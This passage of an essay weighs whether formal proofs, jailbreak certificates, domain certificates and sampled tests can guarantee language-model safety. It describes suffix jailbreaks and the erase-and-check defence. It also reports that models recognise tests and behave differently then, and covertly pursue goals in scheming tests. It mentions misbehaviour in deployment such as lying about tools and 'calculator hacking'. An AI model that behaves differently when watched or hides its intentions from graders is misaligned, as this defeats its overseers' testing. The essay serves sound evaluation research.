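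These proofs cover inputs of unlimited length, which no method based on small perturbations does. But they apply to programs that the researchers' software learned directly from example texts, with no trained transformer involved. A transformer trained on the same examples might behave differently from the program on a text outside those examples. To use this method on an existing model, developers would need a way to extract a program from the model's weights and prove that the program matches the model.

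*Compact proofs* deal with the weights of an actual trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

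The network has only $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can test them all. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. They also showed that if such a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on related inputs with four. Using this, they proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation of how the network works took about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

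This guarantee has an advantage over robustness because it covers the network's accuracy on all its inputs, not just the neighbourhood of a few. However, the proofs that took less computation lost accuracy, and the problem behind this is likely to get worse in larger models. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and the remainder looks like noise. This noise mostly cancels out in the real network, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why the noise cancels. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the noise cancels.

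*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions two follow-up studies and presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee. Judging explanations may turn out to be their main use. Researchers can use even a loose guarantee to see which parts of a network they have not understood.

### The size of the gap

The six-layer models that Liu and colleagues verified have about 9.4 million parameters each, estimated from the stated layer widths and excluding the table that converts words into numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 19,000 times as many. Developers of today's leading models generally do not publish parameter counts. The competition's road-scene networks are larger than the six-layer models, but they have only five inputs, which makes them much easier to analyse than a text model of the same size.

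More hardware may narrow this gap. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes the techniques that developers use to split the training of large models across many processors and applies them to verification. But using more processors does not tighten the bound that a calculation produces, and a bound that is too loose cannot prove the property. Parameter counts can also be a misleading guide to how hard a model is to verify, as they were in the competition's results for VGG-16. The model's depth, its normalisation and the range of inputs the property covers probably matter more.

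A fairer test would use the airline's classifier of defect reports, but with a commercial language model of several billion parameters as the classifier and its softmax, layer normalisation and arithmetic unchanged. Researchers would take 1,000 new reports and try to prove, for each, that no combination of listed synonyms changes the classification. Succeeding for 90 per cent of the reports at an affordable cost, with the proofs confirmed by an independent program, would refute the argument that transformers are too large to verify, at least for tasks that need only one token. If the share proved did not fall as models grew from ten million to 100 million to a billion parameters, most sceptics would probably concede before anyone tested the largest models.

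It is harder to say what would show that proofs cannot reach transformers. Sceptics would need evidence about trained transformers, such as a demonstration that the length of the shortest proof of their robustness grows exponentially with the number of layers. Repeated failure would show only that nobody had yet found a good method, and the improvements of 2026 are a reason not to treat current limits as permanent. A new theorem about worst cases would be insufficient for the same reason as the existing ones.

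## Whether a guarantee can be stated for free-form text

Verification tools prove that one score stays above another. Even if they worked on the largest transformers, the airline would still have to decide what to prove about a page of maintenance advice.

### From a label to a judgement

A classifier's requirement is a *predicate*, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. The runway detector is right if its answer matches the label, which a program can check from those two values alone.

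Such a condition is much harder to write for free-form text. "Fit a new seal" and "replace the seal" give the same advice, so a program that compared answers word for word would reject many good ones. An explanation of how to disable a cargo hold's smoke detector could help an engineer service it, or help someone start a fire unnoticed. If both people type the same question, no program given only the question and the answer can judge both cases correctly.

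Developers instead write standards that rely on judgement, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also added guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

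Some requirements in this framework are still close to predicates. In one test from Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. A short program could count the haiku in the reply.

Other requirements are very different. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. A program checking compliance would have to determine whether this user would regret the email and whether the model pressed the point too hard. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

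OpenAI does not present the Model Spec as a formal specification. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that the document is mainly for people and that its guidance for grey areas works "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule".

Guo and Wolfe use another language model to grade compliance. The grader receives the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that test, and gives a score from 1 to 7. They take the median of five scores and count 6 or 7 as compliant. Across 596 prompts, compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should be enough for the grader in theory, but the rubrics make grading more accurate in practice.

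Without rubrics, graders often disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models an earlier version of the Spec and asked them to judge responses from five OpenAI models. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the three scored 0.42. The requests were meant to be difficult. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Newer models might agree more often, but they could agree on a wrong reading of the Spec.

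No one can therefore yet prove that an answer complies with the Model Spec. Researchers who offer guarantees about text have replaced this kind of requirement with one that a program can check, so the value of their guarantees depends on how well the replacement matches the original requirement.

### Harmful requests with added tokens

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks consist of the harmful request followed by a string of apparent gibberish, which attackers find by automated search. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a defence against them called *erase-and-check*. It uses a filter that labels any text harmful or safe, and a limit $d$ on the number of tokens to erase:

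1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to the last $d$.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to the end. One of the erased versions is then exactly $P$. If the filter flags $P$ by itself, erase-and-check must flag $P + \alpha$, whatever the added tokens are. Averaged over any collection of harmful requests,

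$$\text{detection rate on } P + \alpha \;\ge\; \text{filter's detection rate on } P \qquad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

Developers can therefore measure the filter on ordinary harmful requests, without generating any attacks, and get a lower bound on its performance against attacks nobody has invented yet.

The same argument works if the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere, as long as the procedure tries every possible erasure. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the number of versions to check grows quickly:

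| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter calls, up to 6 added tokens | Filter calls, up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.3 billion | $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model, flagged 92 per cent of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier they had trained for the task, flagged all 120 of the harmful requests they had kept for testing. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, it correctly passed 97 per cent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98 per cent with DistilBERT. Handling scattered tokens was slow even in their tests, where DistilBERT took an average of 28 seconds per prompt to cover up to six.

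Erase-and-check is a large improvement over the DistilBERT filter alone. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the filter directly, 20 added tokens got every harmful prompt past it. With erase-and-check, that attack cannot succeed on any prompt the filter recognises as harmful without the added tokens.

However, the certified figure of 100 per cent comes from 120 requests in the same dataset that supplied the training examples. By the $3/n$ bound, the filter could still miss up to 2.5 per cent of similar requests, and the result gives no bound for other kinds of request. An attacker can also rephrase the request, translate it, or spread it over several messages. The certificate does not cover these attacks, because they do more than add tokens to a request that the filter already flags. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the original request to future work.

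The theorem also holds for a filter that labels every text harmful. Such a filter would have a certified detection rate of 100 per cent, and only the test on safe prompts would show that it is useless. Erasing more tokens makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless question can look harmful when cut short, as when "How do I kill a background process?" becomes "How do I kill a".

### Staying on topic

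Erase-and-check concerns the prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the probability of particular responses, for every possible prompt. The method is meant for assistants with a narrow purpose, such as a health service's chatbot that an attacker tries to use for advice on tax fraud.

Their method, VALID, needs two language models. The large model $L$ writes the responses. A small *guide model* $G$, which has learned only from text on the permitted topic, calculates how probable each response is as a piece of text on that topic. It never sees the prompt. Write $L(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the large model gives exactly the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $G(y)$ for the guide's probability. For a response of $N$ tokens, the system accepts $y$ only if

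$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where the developers choose $k$. If the response fails this test, the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The bound follows in two steps. A response that fails the test never reaches the user. For one that passes, rearranging the inequality gives $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, so each attempt produces it with at most that probability. With up to $T$ attempts, the probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the whole system gives this response satisfies

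$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit.

For example, take $k = 5$, $T = 1$ and responses of 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token of an off-topic response an average probability of $2^{-10}$ (about one in 1,000), then $G(y) = 2^{-200}$ and the bound is $2^{100-200}$, or about $10^{-30}$. If it gives each token of an on-topic response a probability of one in eight, the bound is $2^{100-60}$, which is far above one and so doesn't restrict that response.

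Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of on-topic responses. At that setting, 95 per cent of the off-topic responses in all three domains had a bound below $10^{-10}$. The medical guide had 184 million parameters, compared with eight billion for the large model, so the test adds little computation.

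Each of these small bounds applies to only one exact sequence of tokens. An off-topic answer with 34 places where either of two words would do has more than $10^{10}$ versions. If each version has a bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds add up to more than one, so they do not limit the chance that the system gives the answer in some form. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all forbidden responses. They instead certify the worst case in a finite list of off-topic responses and call the result a *domain certificate* at level $\varepsilon$.

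They suggest $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a system that answers ten requests a second and may give one response from the list a year. Such a system answers about 315 million requests a year, so the figure meets that limit if the list contains only one response. With a list of 1,000, the certificate would allow up to about 315 listed responses a year if attackers sent every request.

A stricter certificate also lowers accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, Emde and colleagues counted an item as correct only if the large model chose the right answer and the system would have accepted the correct written explanation. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with VALID and their own method, PRISM, in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*. PRISM takes a guide model pretrained on general language and trains it further on both medical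 and non-medical responses.

| Method | No certificate | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues reported it | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang, Qian and colleagues reported it | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, guide that gives probabilities (best version) | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, guide that classifies responses | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

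The two sets of results for VALID differ widely. This may be partly because Zhang, Qian and colleagues used a different list of off-topic responses, adding real and synthetic chatbot conversations to the encyclopaedia-style questions in the original test. A single off-topic response to which the guide assigns a fairly high probability is enough to require a lower $k$, which makes the system reject more medical answers. If so, a certificate level is hard to interpret without knowing which off-topic responses were on the list.

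The last row should be read with caution, because the derivation shows that the bound holds for any positive score in place of $G(y)$, even one that is not a probability. If a classifier separates the two kinds of text well, its developers can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like by stretching its scores. This probably explains why accuracy is the same at both levels. The certificate is true, but in effect it shows only that a classifier that ignores the prompt rejects every response on the list.

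Ignoring the prompt protects the system from manipulation but also causes errors. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad answer to one about how often to shower. A guide for tax advice would accept it in both cases. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

The certificate also concerns the topic of a response and not its truth, so it would not rule out a wrong torque setting from the maintenance assistant. Zhang, Qian and colleagues reversed the correct PubMedQA answers and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false ones. VALID's original guide ranked a true explanation above a false one about 80 per cent of the time, and PRISM's classifier did so 92 per cent of the time.

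### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, address truth more directly. They use conformal prediction, which guaranteed earlier that a set of classes would include the right one at a chosen rate. Here it guarantees that an answer contains no false claims at a chosen rate, and the system achieves this by deleting claims:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. One way to score a claim is to ask the question several more times and see how often the new answers support it.
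2. For $n$ calibration questions, people check every claim against a reference. The developers then find the lowest threshold for each answer at which all the remaining claims are correct, and stay correct if the threshold rises further.
3. They sort these $n$ thresholds and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
4. In use, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold.

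Suppose one calibration answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. Its threshold has to be just above 0.6, which removes the false claim but also the true claim scored 0.4. With 99 calibration answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the developers use the 90th smallest threshold. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, there is at least a 90 per cent probability that its threshold is no higher than this, in which case every claim the system keeps is correct. The guarantee covers the whole answer, so it avoids the compounding of errors from token to token.

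Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30 to 80 per cent on FActScore, a test of factual writing, from 78 to 93 per cent on the question set NaturalQuestions, and from 75 to 95 per cent on the mathematics problems in MATH. They report that the filtered answers kept the majority of their claims, though nearly half could have been removed.

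The system should have to delete more text as the target gets stricter. Under the theorem, an empty answer counts as correct, so the system can meet almost any target by deleting enough. An error rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration answers. With exactly that many, the threshold would be the highest that any of them needed, so one confidently stated falsehood in the calibration data could force the system to delete nearly everything it writes.

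Deleting a true claim can also make an answer dangerous. Suppose the assistant writes "replace the bolt if it is worn" and "tighten it to 60 newton metres". If the system deletes only the first claim because it has the lower score, the remaining instruction is correct and the guarantee holds, but the engineer may tighten a worn bolt.

A similar problem arises with calculations. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes the original scoring rule as "independent" because it scores each claim separately, based only on whether the reference supports it. The system can therefore delete the third step of a derivation and keep the fourth, so the reader sees a true statement without the step that justifies it.

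"Correct" in this guarantee means whatever the checkers accepted. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the theorem holds for any definition of support, whether the judge is an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact-checker. If the checkers use the maintenance manual as their reference and it contains an error, the system will count that error as correct.

### Sampling from a distribution of conversations

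Testers can also bound a model's failure rate over a stated distribution of conversations. They write a program that generates conversations at random, run the model on $n$ of them, have a judge mark each one, and calculate a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate. The program has to play the user, because each user message depends on the model's last reply. The limit is again $3/n$ if there are no failures, and about 1.8 per cent if there are 11 in 1,000 conversations.

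This kind of certificate works for any model, any length of conversation and any property that the judge can assess. It lets testers state that "with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1.8 per cent of conversations from this generator fail according to this judge". The results change considerably if the testers replace the generator or the judge.

The experiment by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues shows how much the choice of generator matters. They had language models write more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving good business advice. They then drew three samples of 1,000 and judged the responses of the same five OpenAI models by a majority vote of the three judges:

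| Where the 1,000 requests came from | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which 12 models from four companies disagreed | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests on which the five OpenAI models disagreed | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The standard error in the first column of results is at most 1.5 percentage points, but the choice of sample changes the figure by 58 points. The choice of judge matters too. In a further sample of the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, and 49.4 per cent of the time when an objection from any one judge was enough to fail a response. More testing would reduce the standard error but would not settle which sample or voting rule is right.

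Guo and Wolfe's compliance rates, from 2026, are not certificates of this kind because the prompts are not a random sample. Guo and Wolfe chose them to cover every part of the Spec that applies to text, mostly with simple everyday requests, and they warn that the scores do not reflect how often each situation arises in use. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent on the 596 prompts, and an error margin of about three points either way would be easy to calculate, but it would assume random sampling.

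A low average failure rate is also weak protection against attackers who make many attempts. The guarantees from erase-and-check and VALID avoid this weakness because they cover the worst prompt in a set rather than the average one.

### When the yardstick is wrong

Every one of these guarantees replaces harm with the verdict of a yardstick: a filter, a guide model, a set of labels, or a judge applied to a distribution. Errors in the yardstick do not always make the guarantee worthless. Suppose a certificate shows that a judge flags at most a share $p$ of answers, and that the judge misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones. If $h$ is the true share of harmful answers, the judge flags at least $(1-m)h$, so

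$$h \le \frac{p}{1-m}.$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000, the limit rises only to one in 900 when the judge misses a tenth of harmful answers, and to one in 100 when it misses nine-tenths. An imperfect judge is therefore tolerable if somebody has measured how often it misses harm in the conversations the assistant will have. The limit can't be corrected in this way for a kind of conversation that the generator left out, because the test contains no information about it.

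Defenders of these methods reply that a true guarantee can be valuable even if it is narrow. Kumar and colleagues argue that attackers keep breaking defences that have only been tested, while a certificate also covers future attacks of the specified type. Emde and colleagues add that a company may have a legal duty to verify its system, which is difficult or impossible if the system responds on any topic. Keeping an assistant on one topic makes the rest of the evidence easier to gather, much as a declared domain does for the runway detector.

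This reply is convincing when the guarantee matches the hazard. A health service that fears embarrassment or misuse has good reason to want a domain certificate. The airline's main hazard, however, is wrong advice about engines. Only deleting doubtful claims addresses that hazard, and its error rates are far higher than maintenance allows. The airline would do better to use the lookup table for torque settings.

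A trial could show whether narrow guarantees hold up. The developers of one assistant would first publish the certificate, the measure used to judge answers, and the limit on harmful answers that these imply. Experts who had not seen the measure's results would then judge a random sample of real conversations, while paid attackers separately tried to break the certificate. Supporting a limit of one harmful answer in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independently sampled answers, none of them harmful. If several assistants stayed within their limits, and attackers succeeded only in ways the certificates had excluded from the start, sceptics would have little left to object to in these narrow applications.

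For a general assistant, researchers should first measure how often people agree on whether an answer breaks the Model Spec. Trained reviewers could read the Spec and independently judge the same few thousand difficult conversations. If they disagreed on one in five even after discussing them, a promise that at most one answer in 1,000 breaks the Spec would have no definite meaning. If they nearly always agreed, the requirement would be definite enough to state, and researchers could focus on building a judge that matches the reviewers' verdicts.

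## Whether test results predict how a language model behaves in use

A measured failure rate applies to the conversations that testers sampled and the judge that marked them, but the airline wants to know how often its assistant will give engineers bad advice next month. The $3/n$ bound holds for next month's rate only if the tests represent real use and the judge is reliable. A language model must also not behave differently because someone is testing it, a condition that nobody had to state for the runway detector.

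### Changing questions and determined users

Testers can estimate how often a runway detector will meet haze or low sun because the weather at an airport is similar from year to year. But people find new uses for a language model as soon as it can do something its predecessor could not. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) lists other reasons why users' questions change, including new tools, world events and the seasons. In its ChatGPT data, the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changes in users' questions were not the only cause.

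The wording of a request can greatly change how often a model complies with it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five fairly small open models comply with harmful requests. Another model reworded each request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the rewording most likely to elicit one. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded the model as safe on that question.

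Some users also look for a language model's failures on purpose, whereas nobody at an airport alters the runway to make the detector fail. These users may only need to repeat the same request. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer to each request, always using the model's most likely next token, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

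### A clean test and ten million requests

Suppose, though, that the test questions match real use perfectly. Testers ask 10,000 questions and find no failures, so they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03 per cent. If people send the model ten million requests a day, that rate allows

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0003 = 3{,}000$$

failures every day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

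Developers need separate estimates for different kinds of failure, and the most serious kinds need the lowest limits. Giving out working instructions for a poison three thousand times a day would be catastrophic, while giving that many clumsy answers would hardly matter.

### Errors by the judge

Testers can't pay experts to read millions of answers, so they usually have another language model grade them. In the experiment by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, any two such graders disagreed on about 30 per cent of responses. If each response has one right verdict, at least one of the two was wrong whenever they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 15 per cent. Graders should make fewer errors on easier requests.

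Even a very good grader can be too inaccurate to measure rare failures. Williams and colleagues report that their grader flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add ten false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than twice the reported rate. People can remove false alarms by reading only the few flagged replies, but finding misses takes much more work. If the grader caught only half of the extremist replies, reviewers would have to read more than 20,000 unflagged replies, on average, to find one that it missed.

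False alarms also matter when researchers ask a question thousands of times. If a model judge wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63 per cent of questions asked 10,000 times each. Angell and colleagues report a similar figure, 64 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B. False alarms are probably not the main reason for that figure, since the same judge found a harmful answer to only 18 per cent of the requests when it marked Olmo-3-7B. But Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are fallible, and a small error rate could noticeably change results of this kind.

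Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade later models in the same series, which might share some of its blind spots. They applied the same graders before and after release, so the two rates are comparable, but agreement between them shows only that developers can predict the grader's verdicts. To detect some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

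### Tests that a model can recognise

The runway detector does not represent whether a picture comes from a test, and it gives the same picture the same scores either way. A frozen language model would likewise give the same distribution of replies to a real conversation and to an exact copy of it in a test. But test conversations usually differ from real ones, and a language model can use the differences to tell them apart, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

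Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools.

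Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Li and colleagues found two flaws in the earlier method. First, Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions for how well they worked on GPT-4.1, and a fixed set of questions can understate another model's score by up to 0.08. Second, the style of the model that wrote a transcript affects how real the transcript looks. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, so a score partly depends on which models wrote the transcripts.

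Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of those from real ChatGPT use. The AUROC was about 0.97. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

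As an extreme case, suppose a model never fails when it classifies a conversation as a test, and fails 1 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognised tests as well as GPT-5.2 did, 10,000 tests would probably reveal no failures, and testers would report a failure rate of at most 0.03 per cent. In real use the model would fail about 0.95 per cent of the time, roughly 30 times the reported limit. More tests of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the reported rate but would not bring it closer to the rate in real use.

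A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals against its developers' wishes), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning 27 per cent of the time that it was probably in an alignment test, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. The 27 per cent figure may understate how often it recognised the tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

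There is nevertheless good evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI accepts that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at first in Anthropic's tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent when researchers suppressed this activity. The intervention might have disturbed other things, so 8 per cent is not necessarily the rate in ordinary use, but the change does show that the original result was unreliable.

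Models' recognition that they are being tested does not explain every good result. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to stop taking covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose only from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. That increase is too small to account for the fall unless the model often recognised tests without writing so. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that has worked out that a situation is simulated may treat a harmful action as harmless.

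### Estimating failures too rare to see

One response to the problem of scale is to measure how close each test question comes to producing a failure, instead of only counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given question produces a bad answer. This is rarely exactly zero. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. They found that for the riskiest questions it approximately follows

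$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest questions in the test.

Suppose that one question in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for one question in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then produce a bad answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, although a test of 1,000 questions would probably have produced no bad answers.

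To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to predict the highest risk in larger ones. When they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of sample size and model, it was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

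Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because it can be calculated without generating any answers, but a model can give the same instructions in many other ways. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key ingredient. The method predicted whether the riskiest question would produce such an answer more than half the time, and it was right in three-quarters of cases. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test questions to ten million daily requests spans four. They also assumed that test questions and real ones come from the same source, so the method accounts for a larger number of questions but not for changes in what people ask.

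Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper way to estimate the probability for each question. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity, draw answers from that version, and correct for having done so. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each harmful answer then counts as only one-thousandth of a failure. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate for the original model is

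$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{500} = 0.0001.$$

Ordinary sampling would produce one failure in about 10,000 attempts on average. In experiments, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the experiments checked it only against samples of 10,000, so nobody has confirmed the figure of one in eight million by counting failures. The method can also miss kinds of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces. It needs access to the model's weights, so an airline that rents a commercial model cannot use it.

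### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests both more realistic and harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to this, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of conversations from real use.

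After release, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with what happened. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of the closest and some of the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
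| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means that a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Calculator hacking and fabricated facts were both forecast to be less common than in the previous model, but both were more common.

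Most forecasts were much better than that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. In 13 cases, the rate of some prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, and the usual tests did so in seven. Across all 27 cases, replaying conversations was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

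The forecasts did less well against the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most, but developers learn which they are only after release. Williams and colleagues also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

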